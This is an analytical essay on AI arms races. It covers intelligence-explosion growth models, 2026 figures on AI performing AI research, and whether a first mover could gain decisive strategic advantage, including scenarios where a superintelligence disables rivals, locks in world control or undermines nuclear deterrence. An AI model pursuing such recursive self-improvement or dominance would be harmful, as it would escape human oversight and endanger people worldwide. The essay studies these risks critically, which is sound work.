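I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In 1998, when he was eighty-two, the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave him a copy after Good's death.

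In the note, Good said he now suspected that the word "survival" in his old sentence should be "extinction". He thought that, because of international competition, "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he called people lemmings.

The passage that Barrat quotes gives no further argument, so it is better evidence of what Good came to believe than of whether he was right. His view still matters because he introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion. He came to see competition between countries as the cause of the disaster, and did not suggest that the right country could avoid it by winning.

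### Joy and Kurzweil on giving up research

Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, challenged the idea that abstaining was futile. In *Wired* in April 2000, he warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might all produce things that copied themselves, so a single mistake or attack could spread without limit. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limits on developing technologies that were too dangerous and on pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

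Joy took the atomic bomb as a warning that a project begun as a race can continue after the rival has dropped out. The American project began partly out of fear that Hitler would get the bomb, but the scientists carried on after Germany surrendered.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed that the dangers were real and said he had helped bring them to Joy's attention. He objected to giving up whole fields, for several reasons:

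- Sick people would lose treatments that the same research could produce.
- Nanotechnology is the result of many separate projects that make things smaller, so there is no central effort to stop.
- Giving up technological advancement would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations".
- Broad bans would push the work underground, where less responsible people, such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on the expertise.

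In another reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a founder of the futurist magazine *Extropy* called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic". This objection differs from the claim that abstaining only helps a rival, because Joy wanted everyone to stop, which would leave no rival to benefit. The difficulty is getting everyone to agree and keep their word.

Kurzweil did support narrow bans. He endorsed a proposed guideline against building devices that could copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked a design in which self-copying devices would have to get their copying instructions from a secure central server. He said that he and Joy disagreed about how broad the bans should be.

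Kurzweil's point about underground work is strongest for research that a small laboratory can do, such as making a dangerous germ. It is weaker for today's most advanced AI, which requires large data centers and chips that few companies can make. A terrorist group could steal or misuse such a system but could hardly develop one. Kurzweil also wrote that underground work would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", but a secret project would still have more trouble recruiting people, buying equipment and sharing results. A ban that delayed a technology by ten years would be useful if people used the time to make it safer.

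His economic point is harder to answer, because a country that gave up AI altogether would lose a great deal even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. But that is a reason to keep using and improving AI in general, and it doesn't settle whether a narrow ban on the most dangerous systems could work.

### Shulman and Armstrong: more reason to race and more reason to agree

Around 2010, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Stuart Armstrong compared a race to superintelligence with the race for nuclear weapons. In the extended abstract of "Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions", they argued that an intelligence explosion would give states more to gain from an agreement than nuclear weapons did, but would also make an agreement harder to reach.

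They expected the main military effect of an intelligence explosion to come from faster invention of other technologies, rather than from automated weapons. A state slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But if an explosion sped up all invention, even a lead of a few months might let one state disarm its rivals safely.

The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs three to eight years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union had help from spies, and Britain had worked on the American project. Shulman and Armstrong thought that a lead of even a few months in AI could secure a lasting monopoly if the intelligence explosion was fast enough. A state that feared a rival's monopoly, or wanted one itself, would have a strong motive to race.

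The same facts also give states more reason to agree. A new nuclear power does not overwhelm the others, because deterrence still works, but an intelligence explosion could leave every other state at the mercy of one. An accident during development could also kill everyone. The whole world would share the risk of moving fast, even though most of the benefits would go to the winner.

An example shows how both motives grow together. Suppose two equally matched countries would each gain 10 by winning a race and lose 20 by losing it. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to lose 5 on average. If both hold back, each gets 0. Suppose also that any race has a 10 percent chance of ending in a disaster in which each country loses 100 and neither wins.

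| Choice | No accident risk | 10 percent risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 each | 0 each |
| Both race | −5 each | −14.5 each |
| Only one races | 10 for the racer, −20 for the other | −1 for the racer, −28 for the other |

With no accident risk, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the stakes were a tenth as large, as they might be without an intelligence explosion, a country would gain only 1 by racing alone, and an agreement would save each only 0.5. Raising the stakes tenfold therefore multiplies both the gain from cheating and the value of an agreement by ten.

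The accident risk turns the game into the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described, in which a country should race only if it expects its rival to. But this happens only if each government believes the risk is high enough. With these numbers, a government that put the risk below about 9 percent would race even if its rival did not. Shulman and Armstrong warned that the powers with the most optimistic estimates of the risk would be the most likely to take the lead.

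Shulman and Armstrong also saw several obstacles to an agreement. AI brings large benefits long before it becomes dangerous, so governments would be reluctant to restrict it over a distant threat. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and special equipment, but AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch those people and computers very closely. Punishment might not work either, because a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion could become strong enough to ignore it. They suggested that early AI systems might eventually help enforce safety rules, if those systems did not cause a catastrophe first.

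### Technologies that states gave up

The claim that someone will always build a powerful technology has exceptions, and Joy cited biological weapons as one. In 1969, President Nixon ended the American program to develop them without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids them, opened for signature in 1972 and now has more than 180 member states.

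The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Someone else did build the weapons, as predicted, and Kurzweil's warning about work going underground was partly borne out. But that did not mean the United States had to build them too. Germ weapons are slow and hard to aim, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It kept its research on defenses and lost little by giving up the rest.

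Human cloning is a different kind of exception. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and a Chinese team reported cloning monkeys in 2018. Dozens of countries forbid cloning to produce a child. The United States has no federal law against it, but nobody has given credible evidence of a cloned baby there or anywhere else. A country has little to gain from one, since a clone starts life as an infant and grows up no faster than anyone else. Cloning shows that people don't build everything they can, but it is weak evidence that they would hold back from a technology with large military and economic benefits.

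Restraint is harder with AI than with human cloning or biological weapons. Companies earn money from each improvement, and no obvious line separates permitted systems from forbidden ones, as the birth of a cloned child does for cloning. The United States could also survive Soviet cheating on biological weapons because its nuclear deterrent still worked. If an intelligence explosion is possible, a country might win the race by cheating once, so other countries would have to discover the cheating in time.

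They may have a better chance of doing so than they had with biological weapons. A germ-weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory, but a data center large enough to train a leading AI model is harder to hide because it uses a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialized chips. Shulman and Armstrong wrote about their worries over verification before AI depended so heavily on such equipment. Inspectors would lose this advantage if better methods let developers build equally dangerous systems with far less computing power.

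## Whether AI can improve itself explosively

The main reason to fear a rival's monopoly on AI is that AI might improve itself too fast for anyone else to keep up. Since I. J. Good proposed an intelligence explosion, economists and philosophers have worked out what one would require. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much AI contributes to their research.

### The condition for an explosion

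Let *A* be the capability of the best AI, and suppose that AI does the research that improves AI. The speed of improvement then depends on how capable AI already is:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*ᵏ

The constant *c* sets the general pace. The exponent *k* stands for how much each gain in capability speeds up the next one.

When capability doubles, the speed of improvement changes by a factor of 2ᵏ, but the next doubling also has twice as far to go. If *k* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If *k* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *k* is above 1, each takes less time, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a limited period. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

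| *k* | First four doublings, in months | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Growth keeps slowing relative to its level |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Infinite after 41 months |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Infinite after 24 months |

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a truly infinite result. Supporters of these models claim only that the equation could describe part of AI's growth, before it reaches some limit. That would be enough to support the case for racing if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it during that period.

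Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that keeps speeding up without more researchers or chips from outside. They point out that a company could automate all of its AI research without achieving this. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, *k* stays below 1, and progress in the automated laboratory slows down as it would in a human one.

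### What determines *k*

Ord starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If *L* is the amount of research labor, then

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

where *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The number λ (lambda) is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many of them achieve less than twice as much. The number β (beta) is above zero, and it is higher when early discoveries use up the easy ideas faster.

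With a fixed number of human researchers, *k* is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so progress can stay exponential only if the number of researchers keeps growing. But if AI does the research, *L* grows along with *A*, because better AI gets more research labor from the same chips. The equation then gives *k* = 1 + λ − β. Growth becomes explosive whenever λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra labor outweighs the extra difficulty.

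For example, suppose λ is 0.7, so doubling the number of AI researchers raises their output by 62 percent. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage gain from a given amount of output by 29 percent. The two effects together make growth 15 percent faster after each doubling. If β is 0.9, the cut is 46 percent, and growth slows by 13 percent instead. Whether growth explodes or slows down therefore depends on a moderate difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find.

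In this version of the model, *A* measures AI's efficiency, or how much work it does with a given amount of computing. The model describes a growing number of AI workers that never become more intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also use its research to become more intelligent. Good had this in mind, but it is much harder to model because researchers do not agree on how to measure intelligence.

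### Why *k* might be high

A human researcher takes decades to raise and train, but a company can run another copy of an AI model as soon as it has the chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that estimates from past research suggest a good chance that each doubling of the AI workforce would lead to at least another doubling, though the returns could also be too low for that.

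AI could improve more than software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes between improvements in software, chip design and the capacity to manufacture chips. Rendall and colleagues add that progress in AI attracts investment, which pays for more research and hardware. A shortage in one part of the process might therefore be temporary if AI could help relieve it.

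Ord retells a 1985 illustration by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does all the work of making computers faster. Each time computers double in speed, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and an infinite number are complete after four years. This corresponds to a *k* of 2 in the equation.

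The forecasts are more modest. According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson thought in March 2025 that the most likely result was three years of AI progress in one year, and that ten years of progress in one was also possible. Those estimates describe a large burst of progress that then runs into limits. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Their opinions deserve some weight, but AI experts have no special knowledge of how AI would affect research in other fields.

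### Ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". The hypothesis, as he defines it, is that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. According to a *Summary* of the paper, he argues that predictions of very fast growth over a long period need unusually good evidence. He also argues that returns on spending have fallen rapidly in fields such as drug and agricultural research, and that even a small loss of research productivity becomes large if it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

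Thorstad's demand for evidence is a reasonable objection to treating an explosion as certain, but a weaker objection to preparing for one, since governments prepare for many dangers they think unlikely. Some defenders of the hypothesis also make a weaker claim than the one he attacks. *Rebooting the singularity* defines the hypothesis as predicting a period of rapid technological progress after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. That could happen without any machine becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

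Computer chips are the best-known case of ideas getting harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that the industry had to increase its research effort eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That fits Thorstad's point about compounding, since each of the roughly 21 doublings required only about 14 percent more effort than the one before.

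But the same figures also help the other side. Suppose the chips themselves had done the research. Each doubling would then have doubled the research workforce, while the next doubling needed only 14 percent more of it. Progress would have accelerated sharply. So diminishing returns don't prevent an explosion unless they are steep enough to cancel the growth of the AI workforce, and in chip research they were far too mild for that. (This assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much, and that nobody has to wait for a factory.)

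The returns to research on AI software appear to be much closer to the threshold for explosive growth. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort that goes into them have both been growing about threefold a year. If efficiency only keeps pace with effort, a growing AI workforce would just about maintain exponential growth, even if nothing else slowed it.

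### Research needs more than researchers

The calculation about chips includes only labor. AI research also needs experiments, data, and people to check the work, and a shortage of any one of them would lower *k* as the others became plentiful.

Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using half of the total computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45 percent. Making it infinitely efficient cuts the total by 50 percent. The gains are rapid at first and then almost stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Some methods of improvement also have a fixed limit. If a piece of software uses chips at 50 percent of their theoretical efficiency, AI can at most double that figure, however intelligent it is.

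Human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic as its AI model, Claude, has written more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That particular bottleneck may not last, since AI can learn to review code too.

Shortages of computing power are harder to remove. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research computing on experiments and 10 percent on the final training of models. If a good idea is of little use until someone has tested it on thousands of chips, a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting. But they might choose their experiments better, or learn more from small ones. The dispute over a software-only explosion depends heavily on how far extra labor can make up for missing computing power. Parker Whitfill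 and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this, but their results were inconclusive.

New algorithms may also depend on larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress in the first and largest stage of training had cut the computing needed by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the biggest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. If many improvements work only at large scale, AI couldn't keep finding useful ones without a growing supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also mention another possible explanation, that companies had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without extra computing power because they were building bigger models every year. Such algorithms may still exist.

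Chips require factories, electricity and public consent, so even a self-improving AI that could design excellent data centers might have to wait for planning permission to build them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects.

AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in "narrow" abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, than in "broad" abilities that matter across the economy. AI might become extremely good at improving its scores on programming tests while making slow progress at running a company or planning a military campaign. They add that a narrow system could discover a method that makes AI better at everything, such as a way to learn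 from far fewer examples.

### How long each round takes

Ord also objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice, AI helps build a new model, a company trains it, and only then can the new model start work on its successor. He calls the time this takes the "generation time".

If *k* = 2, *c* = 1 and capability starts at 1, capability in the continuous equation becomes infinite after one unit of time. If improvement instead comes in rounds that each take one unit of time, and AI can use an improvement only once its round is finished, capability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. It grows very fast but is finite at every date. Ord proves that capability stays finite in any such process unless the rounds keep getting shorter, fast enough that infinitely many fit into a limited time.

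He thinks that is very unlikely. AI could take seconds to redesign the software around a model, but that software is a small part of what makes a model good. A better method for the main stage of training takes months to develop, and a successor to today's best chipmaking machines could take decades. AI might greatly shorten these times, but he expects each to reach some minimum.

In one path he considers plausible, growth is at first exponential at the pace of human researchers, then accelerates as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth is exponential again at a much faster rate, and it eventually levels off.

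This is a strong objection to the singularity in the equation, but it is little reason to worry less about a race. In the example, an 1,800-fold increase took only four rounds. Ord himself warns that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, because every year would then bring a decade of progress.

### What AI was doing in AI research by 2026

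In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale it used, which the research group Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

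Claude led 26 percent of the work Anthropic measured in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

That is a very large change in six months, but the method has limits. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* calls the index a prototype and reports that Anthropic compiled it from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Outsiders cannot check the records, and a model relying on people's messages about a task might misjudge who led it.

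An index of this type measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes, so even a perfect one would not measure *k*. Claude could lead every task and progress could still slow if the remaining ideas were hard enough to find.

Cunningham and colleagues collected other signs of progress:

- At choosing what to do next in AI research, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Claude models released in 2025 had managed 50 percent.
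- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- The best models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimization problem. They still failed most complex debugging problems.

The first result is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion, because skeptics often say that AI can carry out research but lacks the judgment to direct it. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a program can be longer without being better.

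### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate whether AI research had already passed the threshold. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their estimate, tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 7 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to roughly triple effective research effort, so they put the threshold at about 15 percent more effort for each additional point.

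They then estimated the actual gain. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. The later Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, whereas a gain of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

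The paper concludes that feedback loops "are not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. It calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the answer does depend heavily on the figures that go into it:

| Assumption changed | Threshold per point | Estimated gain per point | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | No |
| AI doubled productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% | No |
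| Research effort grew ninefold a year, not threefold | 31% | 9% | No |
| Algorithms improved tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% | Yes |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% | Yes |

Each change is possible. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold figure is probably too high, and technical workers in a separate survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. On the other hand, one 2026 estimate is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. The gains may also have come mostly from recent models, in which case an average over 16 points understates the value of the latest points.

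The staff's figure is also weak because it measures help with people's tasks, and people are only one input to research. If engineers can do twice as much but the number of chips stays the same, total research effort less than doubles. The "no" is therefore more likely than the "yes", but not by enough to be confident.

### Why the speed of progress cannot settle it

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, where a disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Similarly, improvements in AI compound if the help each one gives to later research outweighs the growing difficulty of that research. Watching whether AI is improving faster can be a misleading way to tell whether it has passed this threshold. Progress can be rapid below the threshold, for example because companies are spending more on chips. AI can also pass it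 while the acceleration is still too small to see.

A graph of AI progress may also bend upward because of the scale used. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved along a roughly straight line when measured by Elo rating, the standard score for players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Optimists and skeptics can both read too much into a trend. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall because it sees no flattening so far. But an S-curve looks exponential at first, so steady growth now is weak evidence about when progress will flatten. Similarly, a few years of slow feedback would not show that the feedback will stay slow.

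Forecasters disagree as well. In August 2025, a group of experts gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in "effective compute", which counts gains from both more chips and better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI able to build its own successor without help. That could happen without an explosion if the successor was only slightly better or took just as long to build.

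The evidence indicates that AI speeds up AI research and that its contribution grew quickly in 2026. Nobody has shown that the process can sustain its own acceleration. A government goes beyond the evidence if it either treats step 1 of the case for racing as established or rules it out.

AI companies have much of the information that could narrow the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and to test in randomized trials how much a more capable model adds to their research. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report how long each round of training takes. If those times began to fall quickly while each new model still brought a large improvement, that would be a much better warning of an explosion than the share of work that Claude leads.

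## Whether being first would bring lasting dominance

Even if AI research does begin to speed itself up, the case for racing also depends on the claim that whoever gets there first gains lasting dominance. A country with the best AI would still have to turn it into power over other countries, some of which have nuclear weapons, before they caught up.

### Bostrom's definition

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls such dominance a decisive strategic advantage. A project has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

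That is a very high standard. A company with most of the world's AI customers doesn't meet it, because a government can still tax the company or break it up. A country whose models are a year ahead doesn't meet it either, unless it could use that year to stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom also distinguished having the advantage from using it. A holder that used it might create a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI.

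Bostrom wrote about "projects", which need not belong to a country. He distinguished the people who build a technology from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but they were controlled by the US military, which answered to an elected government. Private companies build today's leading American models. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalize any project that seemed close to an intelligence explosion. Unless the government took control, an American company that won the race would hold the advantage itself.

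Other writers applied the idea to the United States and China. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term. Amodei's phrase seems weaker, since a country can be sure of winning a war and still be unable to dictate to the rest of the world.

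### What a six-month lead is worth

Bostrom thought that whether the first project would dominate depended mainly on the length of the "takeoff", his word for the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasted hours, days or weeks, the leading project would almost certainly complete it before any other project began its own. If it lasted many years, several projects would rise together and none would get far enough ahead to dominate.

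Bostrom gave an example of a takeoff that lasts twelve months, in which one project starts six months before its rival. After nine months the leader's AI reaches the "crossover", where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. It reaches strong superintelligence in month 12. The rival's AI reaches the crossover in month 15 and strong superintelligence in month 18. For six months, only the leader has a superintelligence. He thought the leader could use that time to disable its competitors and make its control permanent.

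How far ahead the leading country gets depends on how capability grows. If capability doubles every four months, a country with a six-month lead is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable as the follower, and that ratio stays constant. If instead each country's capability is proportional to 1 divided by the time left before its intelligence explosion peaks, the ratio increases. The follower always has six months longer to go than the leader, so the ratio grows without limit as the leader nears its peak.

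| Time the leader has left | Leader's multiple, steady doubling | Leader's multiple, runaway growth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1 month | 2.8 | 7 |
| 0.1 month (about three days) | 2.8 | 61 |

A year before the peak, the leader has a smaller lead under runaway growth than under steady doubling, so a small gap between two countries today is weak evidence that the gap will stay small. But under runaway growth, nearly all of the leader's advantage appears in the last few weeks before the peak, and it would never appear if AI reached some limit before then.

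Growth must also stop somewhere. Suppose both countries face the same ceiling, at the level the leader reaches with a tenth of a month to go. The follower catches up six months later, but for the first five of those months the leader remains at least eleven times as capable. An explosion thus gives the leader a temporary advantage, which becomes lasting dominance only if the leader uses it to stop the follower.

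The argument that being first would bring lasting dominance mostly depends on an intelligence explosion. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this point in a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He agreed that a very fast change in capability would bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Otherwise, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

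### From capability to power

A country that is 61 times as capable at designing things doesn't have 61 times as many weapons, because it still has to build them. The political scientist James Fearon discusses this difference in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In his example, an AI has a brilliant idea for a swarm of drones, but someone still has to build the factories and settle thousands of small questions about design and production, and then the armed forces have to learn to use the drones.

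Better AI could shorten all of this, and automated factories could shorten it a great deal, but someone would have to build them first. A leader only six months ahead would have to rely mostly on software and existing equipment. It might attack computer networks, spread propaganda, or find better ways to use the weapons it already had. So short a lead would rule out many of the more spectacular routes to dominance, though cyberattacks alone could do enormous damage.

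The leading project might also be too small to dominate. Christiano noted that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became a thousand times as productive. This objection has become much weaker since 2014. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), which summarizes Stanford University's AI Index, puts private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion. That would have to grow 35-fold to reach $10 trillion, while Christiano's project would have had to grow 10,000-fold. But the American total is spread across many competing companies, and no single project controls it.

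Even far greater power may not be enough to dominate. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, all fought against much weaker opponents. American forces overthrew the Afghan and Iraqi governments within weeks, so these wars were not all the complete failures he considers them, but controlling what happened afterward was much harder, and the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021. A leader in AI might not need to govern its rival, though. It might be able to keep its lead just by repeatedly disabling the rival's data centers, which is a much smaller task than occupying a country.

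People who expect dominance cite the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors. Members of Katja Grace's reading group debated the same example. One argued that a few hundred men had defeated millions. Others replied that much of the Spanish success was due to European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI would find human allies too.

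His answer is good, but a bigger problem with the comparison is that the Aztecs and Incas had no way to strike back at Spain, while China has several hundred nuclear warheads.

### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

A nuclear power can deter an invasion if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to destroy the attacker's cities. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI could undermine this deterrent, either by finding and destroying every submarine and mobile missile launcher or by making a missile defense that lets nothing through. The Modern War Institute article adds a third possibility, a "wonder weapon" that gets past cyber defenses and disables the enemy's command systems.

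Fearon thinks none of these is likely to work. He begins with North Korea, which has a tiny economy, less than half the population of South Korea, and 7 percent of the population of the United States. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, even though America has thousands more warheads. So even if AI made one country vastly richer, that country could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

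To escape this, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defense. Fearon argues that a first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, all of which would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. Even one surviving weapon could destroy a city. Suppose a country has 100 hidden weapons and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 63 percent. If the attacker's success rate is 99.9 percent, the chance is still almost 10 percent. The attacker would also have to rely on these success rates without testing them.

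The defender could also respond. Fearon goes through several threats and offers countermeasures:

| What AI might do | What a nuclear power could do about it |
|---|---|
| Break into command systems | Cut them off from outside networks and use codes on paper |
| Find submarines in the open ocean | Use decoys, or move submarines to large inland lakes |
| Intercept every missile | Use missiles that change course at random, or hide bombs in the enemy's country in advance |
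| Predict an attack | Choose the plan by tossing a coin in private |

He admits that some of these measures would be costly and dangerous, and that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals and presidents. But he adds that such a world might have at least five problems worse than nuclear weapons.

Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is assumed to be beyond what people can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They also cite a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason not to rely on any particular countermeasure, but, like Vinge's limit to prediction, it is equally a reason for a government not to count on superintelligence for victory.

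Timing is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument. He expects a country whose deterrent is weakening to repair it, and LawAI, a group that works on law and AI, likewise argues that states would harden their arsenals if AI seemed about to neutralize them. But a new class of submarines takes many years to build, so in a six-month intelligence explosion a country would have to rely mostly on the forces it already had. Decoys and hidden bombs take less time, and submarines already at sea are available immediately. Fearon's argument is therefore strongest for countries that already have many well-hidden weapons, and it doesn't apply to countries that have none.

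Fearon's argument also allows for large gains that fall short of dominance. He thinks an early user of AI could seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power did not consider vital. In a Chinese attack on Taiwan, for example, he says better targeting could help disable American forces in the region. The United States could lose a great deal this way without coming under Chinese rule.

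If deterrence holds, it protects whichever country loses the race. The United States has thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines, and would keep them if China built superintelligence first.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States had sole possession of a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb, for four years. A talk published by Carnegie Council (2010) dates this monopoly from the destruction of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949.

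With its atomic monopoly, the United States could threaten Soviet cities without fear of a reply in kind, and it could bring most of its troops home from Europe without leaving its allies defenseless. But the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces began a blockade of West Berlin that June. The Americans and British beat the blockade by flying in food and coal.

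The American nuclear monopoly also did not last. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up its monopoly and an international agency would control nuclear technology. Bostrom explains that the great powers would also have lost their UN Security Council vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

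Bostrom names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann among those who advocated threatening or launching a first strike. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that the United States could have attacked and "automatically" won, and that von Neumann's logic was sound even though acting on it would have been monstrous.

That overstates what the monopoly could do. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in 1948. A commenter in KatjaGrace's reading group noted that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. He thought that the loss of a few cities would have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can know whether it would have, but the monopoly clearly did not guarantee victory. Bostrom is more careful, and says only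 that the United States "may have had" a decisive military advantage.

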